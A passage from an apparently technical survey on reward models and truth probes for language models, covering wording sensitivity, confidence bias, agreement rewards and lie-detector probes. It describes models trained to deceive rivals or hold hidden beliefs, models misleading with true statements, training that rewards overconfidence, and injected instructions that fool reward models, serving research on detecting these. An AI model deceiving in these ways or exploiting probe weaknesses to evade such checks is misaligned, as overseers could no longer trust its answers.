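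2. *In an implicit model*, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the third response and one from a training response. When the third response has the same token as the chosen one in a similar context, it gains.
3. When the tokens differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, the third response can lose. "Yes" and "certainly" compete for the same position, so training that favours "yes" can lower the score of "certainly".

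This is the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described, now affecting what the model learns. Suppose a model can give four one-word replies, and training on "yes" over "no" raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. With β set to 1, the scores are:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
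| "no" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.36 |
| "certainly" | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| "nope" | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

"Certainly" loses probability although it means the same as "yes", and it ties with "nope". More training on the same pair will not break the tie. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that did not appear in training, however long the training lasts. The proof covers any training set of one-token responses, provided that the activations stay fixed and the model can fit the training data. This happens because softmax divides by the same total for both responses, and the total cancels out in the loss. Training therefore changes only the logits of tokens in the training set, and the probabilities of all other tokens rise or fall by the same factor. An explicit model can rank unseen tokens correctly under the same conditions if the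 tokens' activations are arranged by meaning.

### Tests on reworded responses

Razin and colleagues then dropped these restrictions and trained all the parameters of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training favoured agreement. The researchers wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing replies for training, and tested the models on new wordings. For example, the agreeing replies ended in "yes" or "sure" during training and in "certainly" or "absolutely" in the test.

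Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. On the reworded replies, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models scored the disagreeing reply higher almost every time. The negative effects in step 3 could cause this. The choice of replies may also have contributed, because two of the four disagreeing replies used in training began with "My judgement", while both reworded agreeing replies began with "My response". A model that had learned to mark down replies beginning with "My" would reject the agreeing ones. Such a model would still be relying on tokens instead of meaning, but this suggests that swapping in a synonym usually lowers accuracy less than it did in this test.

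A larger test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on preferences between chat responses or between solutions to maths problems, and measured how often each model ranked the better response higher.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat | Same chat, in French or Spanish | 0.645–0.662 | 0.612–0.616 |
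| Chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Maths | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths from another collection | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit models were more accurate than implicit ones on paraphrases and translations. But paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by about 0.07, and translation lowered it by about 0.10 for explicit models and only 0.03 for implicit ones. Most of the explicit models' advantage on reworded chat existed before the rewording. Razin and colleagues argue that this earlier advantage has the same cause, since ordinary test responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but the chat results alone don't establish it.

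Implicit models did better when chat-trained models judged maths and code, and the researchers leave the reason for future work. However, an implicit model's scores are a poor guide to whether two wordings make the same claim.

Some researchers had suggested another explanation for the gap, that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. The task is to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it couldn't write a single valid route.

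For a third kind of reward model, they asked the language model whether the response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This is P(True) with extra training. Like the explicit models, it ranked the reworded agreeing and disagreeing replies perfectly.

### reWordBench

Explicit reward models can also be sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered items from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better response with a worse one, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. It tested ten reward models that led the RewardBench rankings in December 2024: seven explicit models and three language models that compared the two responses directly.

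Many of the 28 changes do more than reword a response, so an average over all of them doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. The table groups some of the changes by what they do and gives the accuracy of Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Type of change | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the claims | Spaces around punctuation | 0.93 | 0.92 |
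| Keeps the claims | Paraphrase by a language model | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Keeps the claims | Answer formats of the two maths solutions swapped | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Adds noise | Neighbouring letters swapped in half the words | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Adds noise | One word deleted | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Adds noise | Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Adds an attack | Better response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 0.95 | 0.81 |
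| Adds an attack | Lines of the better program marked "bad" and of the worse one "good" | 0.99 | 0.42 |

Paraphrasing reduced this model's performance by 10 points, more than scrambling letters in half the words did. Part of that drop may be legitimate. One language model paraphrased both responses, which could remove differences in style that had made one of them better. Wu and colleagues also checked only a small sample of the paraphrases, so others may have changed the meaning in places.

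Swapping the answer formats gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't change which answer is right. In RewardBench's maths items, every better solution puts its final answer in a box and every worse one puts it under an "Answer" heading. The 14-point fall after the swap suggests that the model was partly judging the format. Razin and colleagues used the same items as their second maths collection, so the explicit models' accuracy of 0.988 there may also be partly due to the format.

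Wu and colleagues then trained reward models of their own to give paraphrases equal scores. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual error:

loss = (score(response) − label)² + 10 × (score(response) − score(paraphrase))²

They compared the result with a model trained in the standard way, averaging over all the changes that apply to each type of item.

| Items | Standard: before → after | Equal scores: before → after |
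|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On hard chat, the new loss cut the drop in accuracy between original and altered items from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came about because accuracy on the original items fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered items rose by only 3.6 points. On safety items, the model trained with the new loss was less accurate on both the original and the altered versions.

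The drop on paraphrases alone shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points on easy chat but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on hard chat, even though the model had trained on paraphrases. Most of the gain on hard chat came from other changes, such as the added instructions and noise.

The new reward models were also useful for choosing responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 samples, or supplied such picks for further training, a language model judge rated the new model's results higher in up to 59% of cases. But a penalty for unequal scores can't teach a reward model which claims are true, because a model that gave every response the same score would never be penalized.

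### Rewards for sounding sure

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" are part of a response's wording, but readers also use them to judge how far to trust the response. If a reward model gives hedged responses lower scores, training on those scores will remove information that readers need.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to the responses in RewardBench, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this score, reward models consistently favoured the confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse one much more often than they did without the scores.

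This gives a plausible reason why models state higher confidence after training on preferences, which can also damage the calibration of their output probabilities. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs correct answers. The first retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, then adjusts the reward:

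reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here ranges from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1.0 and the recent average is 0.4, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 1.48, while stating 0.2 gives 0.64. If the response scores −0.2 with the same average, stating 0.9 gives −0.68 and stating 0.2 gives 0.16.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without reasoning first. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

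| Question set | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.068 / 0.65 | 0.027 / 0.61 | 0.032 / 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 / 0.58 | 0.121 / 0.56 | 0.046 / 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 / 0.54 | 0.399 / 0.58 | 0.349 / 0.49 |

Both corrections lowered the calibration error, but the stated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

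The adjusted reward also gives the model no incentive to state an intermediate confidence. Because the reward is linear in stated confidence, the model does best by stating the maximum when the expected score is above average and zero when it is below average. Under a proper scoring rule, a model that is 60% confident would do best by stating 60%. Stated confidence is also a prediction of the reward model's score, which may be high for a false answer.

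Language models used as judges can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response was correct. The researchers had added confident phrases to some copies of each response and hedges to others, without changing the answer. The table shows how often two of the judges were right about GPT-4's answers.

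| Judge | Answers | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Incorrect | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Incorrect | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Hedges made the smaller judge reject about half of the correct answers. It also caught more incorrect answers, but only because it rejected more answers of every kind. Human judges assessed answers by their correctness and showed no such bias. The larger Llama model was much less affected, and newer judges may do better still. Even so, it is worth checking for this bias in any model used to grade hedged answers.

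In another comparison, adding hedges to a stronger model's responses made the judges switch more than 30% of their preferences to a weaker model. Training on these preferences would teach a model to stop hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models tended to answer without expressing certainty or doubt, and that they overused confident phrases when they did express either. This is consistent with the effect of training on such preferences, although the text the models learned from could have had the same effect.

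### Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

When developers do have correct answers, they can reward a model for matching them, but a program that compares strings will reject correct answers in other words. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid comparing answers. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The program replaces the answer with the reference answer.
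3. The program computes the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer after that reasoning, and averages these probabilities.
4. It subtracts the same average computed without the reasoning, and sets negative results to 0.

The reward is therefore how much the reasoning raised the probability of the reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues found the string probability, which is the product of the token probabilities, too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. In their example, changing the token probabilities from 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 multiplies the product by five but only raises the average from 0.54 to 0.55.

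Averaging can give faulty reasoning too high a score, which step 4 partly corrects. Suppose the reference answer is "Francis Crick", and faulty reasoning leads the model to give "Francis" a probability of 0.02. Once the program supplies "Francis", the model gives "Crick" 0.98, so the average is 0.50. If the model gives "Francis" 0.10 without the reasoning, and "Crick" 0.98 again, that average is 0.54. The reasoning lowered the average, so the final reward is 0.

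To check the reward, people labelled eight responses to each of 50 general questions. A rule-based checker separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.61, and a model trained to check answers reached 0.69. The probability reward did at least 20% better than the trained checker. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the probability reward scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, compared with 52.2% when trained with the rule-based checker. Multiplying the token probabilities instead of averaging them lowered the score to 33.5%.

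The reward still depends on one wording of the answer. Suppose the reference answer to the museum question is "1987", a single token. After one line of reasoning, the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.3 and "In 1987" a probability of 0.6. After another, it gives "1987" and the wrong answer "1978" 0.5 each. The first line leads to the right claim 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, but the second gets the higher reward before the subtraction in step 4, 0.5 against 0.3. Averaging can't help when the answer is a single token. Asking for answers in a fixed, short format reduces the problem.

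### Rewards from agreement

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method that rewards answers without comparing them to known correct ones. EMPO samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and rewards each answer with the fraction of samples in its group. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), EMPO groups maths answers with text-matching rules and other answers with an entailment classifier.

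If six of ten answers to the museum question are 1987, three are 1978 and one is 1986, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.46, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.18. The results are 0.78, −0.89 and −2.0, so training makes 1987 more likely and the other two less likely. The average reward is highest when every run gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

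EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model more consistently choosing good lines of reasoning it had learned before this training, not to new skills. The method works when a model's most common answer is right more often than a single run is.

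The same training can make an answer's share a poor measure of confidence. Suppose a base model's leading answer has a share of 0.60 on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them, so the share is calibrated. On the other 40 questions, the right answer has a share of 0.20. A single run is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. If training continued until every run gave the leading answer, accuracy would rise to 60%, but every share would be 1.00, so the model would be overconfident by 40 points.

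Zhang and colleagues recognise that a model could earn this reward by becoming confident in wrong answers. They therefore train only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The lower threshold stops training on a question before the runs agree completely, which limits overconfidence. But a question that the model mostly answers wrongly can still fall between the thresholds.

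### When the model is wrong most of the time

The three kinds of reward have different effects on errors. Suppose the museum opened in 1987 and the model usually answers 1978.

| Reward | Every run answers 1978 | Six runs in ten answer 1978, the rest 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on preferences | Favours the best-liked wording of 1978 | Favours whichever responses the reward model scores higher |
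| Probability of the reference answer | Favours reasoning that makes "1987" less unlikely | Favours reasoning that leads to "1987" |
| Agreement between answers | No effect | Favours 1978 |

When responses all make the same false claim, a reward model can score them differently only for their wording or other content, so training may make the falsehood more persuasive without correcting it. Of the three signals, only the reference answer reliably favours the truth, and only if the reference is right. Even a correct reference may have little effect on an error to which the model gives high probability. Yu, Ji and colleagues drop questions on which the rewards vary little, and these will often include questions where every run gives the correct answer almost no probability.

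Rewarding agreement does the most damage when the model is wrong often but not always. Before training, a user who sampled several answers would have had reason to doubt 1978, because four runs answered 1987. After training, most or all of the runs answer 1978, so semantic entropy is low and sampling no longer reveals the error. The reward that Yu, Niu and colleagues proposed in 2026 avoids this by favouring agreement only among correct answers, but it needs an answer key.

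## Reading truth from internal activations

A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Even when the model repeats one falsehood in every run, its activations might still differ between that falsehood and a truth. A *truth probe* uses activations to predict whether a statement is true. Outsiders can train one only on models with published weights, because most commercial services don't reveal activations.

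### Training a probe

Each layer of a language model computes a list of activations for every token. In most chatbots information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually read the activations at or near the end of a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual training:

1. Collect statements and label them true or false.
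2. Run each one through the model and save the activations of its last token in one layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

The simplest probe is linear. Like an explicit reward model, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, but it then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

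Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, often called a truth direction.

Levinstein and Herrmann note that researchers intend a probe's output as a subjective probability, but nothing in the probe's training makes it the model's credence. The labels come from people, so at best the output estimates how often statements with similar activations were true in the training set. Suppose half of the training statements were true and the probe gives a new statement 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only a tenth of the statements in actual use are true, the base odds are 1 to 9, so the new statement's odds should be 4 × 1/9, a probability of 0.31.

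The probe may also rely on information that the model never uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. High probe accuracy establishes only the first of these conditions.

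### Contrast-consistent search

Labelled training is also limited to claims that people can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a truth direction without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. *Write pairs.* Turn each question into two texts, such as "Did the museum open in 1987? Yes" and "Did the museum open in 1987? No".
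2. *Save the activations* at the last token of each text.
3. *Normalise.* Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the word at the end.
4. *Fit a linear probe* that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimising

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

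The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, compared with 0.25 if it gives both 0.5. To answer the question, the program averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), which gives 0.75 in this example.

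Probabilities that sum to 1 are coherent, but they need not be calibrated. Values of 0.75 and 0.25 give a loss of 0.0625, while 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, even when the probe has the answer backwards. Minimising the loss therefore always pushes the probe towards certainty. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, though they describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

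CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

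### Other features that satisfy the loss

Properties other than truth also fit these constraints. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits them perfectly. For example, a probe has zero loss on every question if it gives "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 for questions containing the letter "z", and the reverse for all others.

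The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training will find it. To test what training finds, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

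A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. For an instruction-tuned model, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

Two simpler methods, which look for the most prominent difference between the activations in each pair, behaved much like CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that one of them is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The sum-to-one rule therefore seems to contribute little. Normalisation removes the effect of the words "yes" and "no", and the probe then finds whatever is most prominent in what remains. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix the normalisation step for cases where something else is more prominent than knowledge.

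### Likelihood and negation

Probes trained with labels misclassified many negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe on LLaMA 30B and trained it on topics other than science. It classified science facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science facts to only 53% to 60%.

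An accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probe used a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. One candidate is string probability. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that LLaMA-2-70B assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country as the next word after "The city of Paris is not in". Across statements about cities, the correlation between log-probability and truth was 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

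Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes only detect likely text by training some on passages with no factual content, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. These probes did well on plain translations but worse than chance on several datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, especially when the training data included opposite statements. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. So these models' activations carry information about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

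Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects what the model writes. They shifted the activations of false statements along it and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 is no effect and 1 matches the model's confidence in true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.85. The direction from ordinary classifier training scored 0.33, although the two probes were similarly accurate. This supports Yetman's distinction between carrying information and playing a causal role. But a direction learned from merely likely text scored 0.70, so the test does not cleanly distinguish truth from likelihood. It also cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because the statements were uncontroversial.

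Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, addressed the negation failure by separating truth from polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In the notation of Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, slightly simplified, the model is

activation = average + *t* × **g** + *t* × *s* × **q**

Here *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector **g** is a general truth direction, and **q** is a truth direction that reverses for negated statements. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along **g** + **q**, while true and false negated statements differ along **g** − **q**.

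This can explain accuracies below 50%. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the direction **g** + **q**. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false ones is proportional to

(**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = |**g**|² − |**q**|²

If **q** is longer than **g**, the gap is negative and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels **q** and leaves **g**. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

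### What rewording does to the signal

The negation tests used probes trained on one kind of sentence and applied to another, so a failure could come from the probe rather than the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, removed that ambiguity by training and testing each probe on text altered in the same way. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

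They used simple true or false statements and question-answer pairs from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. For each altered dataset, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activations of the last token, and also computed P(True) from the model's output. They compared each AUROC with the average *perplexity* of the text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so if that mean is 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

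On unaltered simple statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the neural-network probe's results for each type of change.

| Change | Does the claim stay the same? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and punctuation noise | Usually, unless a name becomes unreadable | AUROC fell in line with the rise in perplexity |
| Unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | Yes | AUROC fell in line with the rise in perplexity |
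| Machine translation into French or Spanish | Yes, if the translation is right | Perplexity hardly rose, but AUROC fell more sharply |
| Negation | No, the truth value flips | Neither changed |

Haller and colleagues found the same decline across datasets and in most models, even on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly. The decline was steepest in the largest Llama model (slope −1.53) and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model (−0.07). The slopes are better evidence that there is a decline than of how large it is, because the paper gives two different values (−1.76 and −0.53) for the neural-network probe with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

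Because the probes were fitted to the altered text, the decline can't be only a failure to transfer. Truth was harder to read from the last token's activations. But a probe trained on negated statements did as well as one trained on the originals, so the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported probably came from their trained probe rather than the model's activations.

The study does not show that the models had lost the knowledge. Changing the word order or adding punctuation may move the relevant information to another token, where these probes would miss it. This can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) doesn't depend on the last token of the statement and its AUROC fell even more steeply on simple statements. Some of the decline may also be reasonable. If a typo makes one city's name resemble another's, a reader should be less sure which claim the sentence makes.

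Haller and colleagues also did not test ordinary paraphrases, such as "It opened in 1987" and "The opening was in 1987", which they considered too hard to generate reliably. Of the changes they tested, reordering words and translating come closest to changing only the wording, and both lowered AUROC. Someone who trains a probe on tidy English statements and applies it to other text faces this weaker signal as well as any failure of the probe to transfer.

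### Role-play and prescribed answers

Chatbots also make statements because someone has told them to, and a probe can track that instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models. Half came from the models as ordinary assistants, and half from the same models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes and their own adaptation of one of them to chat.

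In the initial test, the character's prompt always preceded the false reply and the assistant's prompt the true one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both replies after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against one other property at a time:

- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the likelier one.
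- *Character's belief.* The prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value of 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
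|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false chat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts in chat format, plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

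Compliance was the hardest test for the earlier probes. All but one scored below 0.5 on it, and that one's scores were inverted on several other tests. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its extra training examples told the model to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, so following instructions no longer meant answering truthfully. Its perfect compliance score is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.98 on role-played replies is stronger evidence, because its training included no role-played characters.

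This benchmark covers only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly. It tests whether a probe can detect when a model's answer contradicts the one it would otherwise give, but not whether the probe can detect the assistant's own errors. Someone who wants a credence in a claim needs a probe that can do both.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the confusion between the true answer and the answer the model is rewarded for giving. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for telling an ally this value and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true and rewarded answers are always the same, so a probe trained only on those exchanges could be detecting either one. With rivals, the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true answer and its AUROC for the rewarded answer must add up to 1.

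For a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, the probe trained on exchanges with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on exchanges with rivals. The information was still in the activations, because an AUROC near 0 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of exchange scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many training examples. Since the prompt states the secret, this probe may only be reading a stored copy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model believed it.

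The same ambiguity affects Long and colleagues' finding that linear probes predict a model's "True" or "False" reply under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Under the deceptive instruction, the labels were the wrong answers the model was told to give, so high accuracy there measures how well the probes predict the reply, not the truth of the statement.

Deception learned in training is even harder to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the probes did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

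Even a perfect truth probe would not flag a misleading reply in which every statement is true. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive in this way.

### Plausible falsehoods

The likelihood tests reduce the worry that probes merely detect probable text, but a probe may still respond to how plausible a claim sounds. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested falsehoods that people once accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After Llama 3.3 70B was trained to imitate historical figures, the once-accepted falsehoods scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before.

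The small rise suggests that playing a character barely changes what the probe measures. But it also implies that these falsehoods scored about 0.38 before role-play, well above the average false statement. They may have scored higher because they resemble claims in serious books, or because they differ from the simple statements in the probe's training set. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

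In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. If the claim was conceivable, the model's activations for it often came to resemble those for genuine knowledge. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge. A probe can therefore miss a false opening date that the model learned from a guidebook, just as sampling does.

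### Where probes transfer

Predicting text could plausibly produce a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. A model that represents which kind of text it is processing can better predict the rest. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false along a line. If this explanation is right, the direction reflects how reliable the surrounding text seems, which would help a probe work on new topics but not detect errors that reliable sources share.

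Several results show such transfer. Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over from number comparisons to Spanish. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) cites work in which probes trained on factual statements also worked on summaries and on answers drawn from a supplied passage. The paper's own measurements suggest a limit. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, adding context changed the truth direction in every layer, and context that contradicted the model's knowledge changed it more than context that agreed with it.

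Comparisons between probes and output-based scores have given mixed results. Probes trained on labelled answers from TruthfulQA beat semantic entropy on that dataset, but semantic entropy did better than a probe in the larger 2024 test. A probe is most likely to be worth the effort when the model consistently repeats its errors and the user has labelled examples close to the intended use.

### Building a training set

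The training data should make truth the only property that predicts the label. Negation makes this easy to see with four sentences:

| Sentence | True? | Contains "not"? | Likely ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | No | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | Yes |

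A probe that uses only the likelihood of the ending classifies two of the four sentences correctly, and so does one that uses only the presence of "not". No weighted sum of those two properties classifies all four correctly, so a linear probe that succeeds must be using something else in the activations. With only the top two sentences, a probe could have classified both correctly from likelihood alone.

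Other properties need the same treatment:

- *Wording.* Write every claim in several ways, including fragments, full sentences and unusual word orders, and include true and false claims in each form. Keep all wordings of one claim together when dividing the data into training and test sets, or the probe can score well by remembering the claim.
- *Likelihood.* Compute the string probabilities and check that they don't predict the labels. In von Klinski and colleagues' forced wrong answers, the false reply received more than 99% of the probability shared by the two options.
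- *Prompt.* Put true and false replies after the same prompt, so that the probe can't learn to recognise an instruction to lie.
- *Prescribed answer.* Include cases where following the instruction produces a true reply and cases where it produces a false one.

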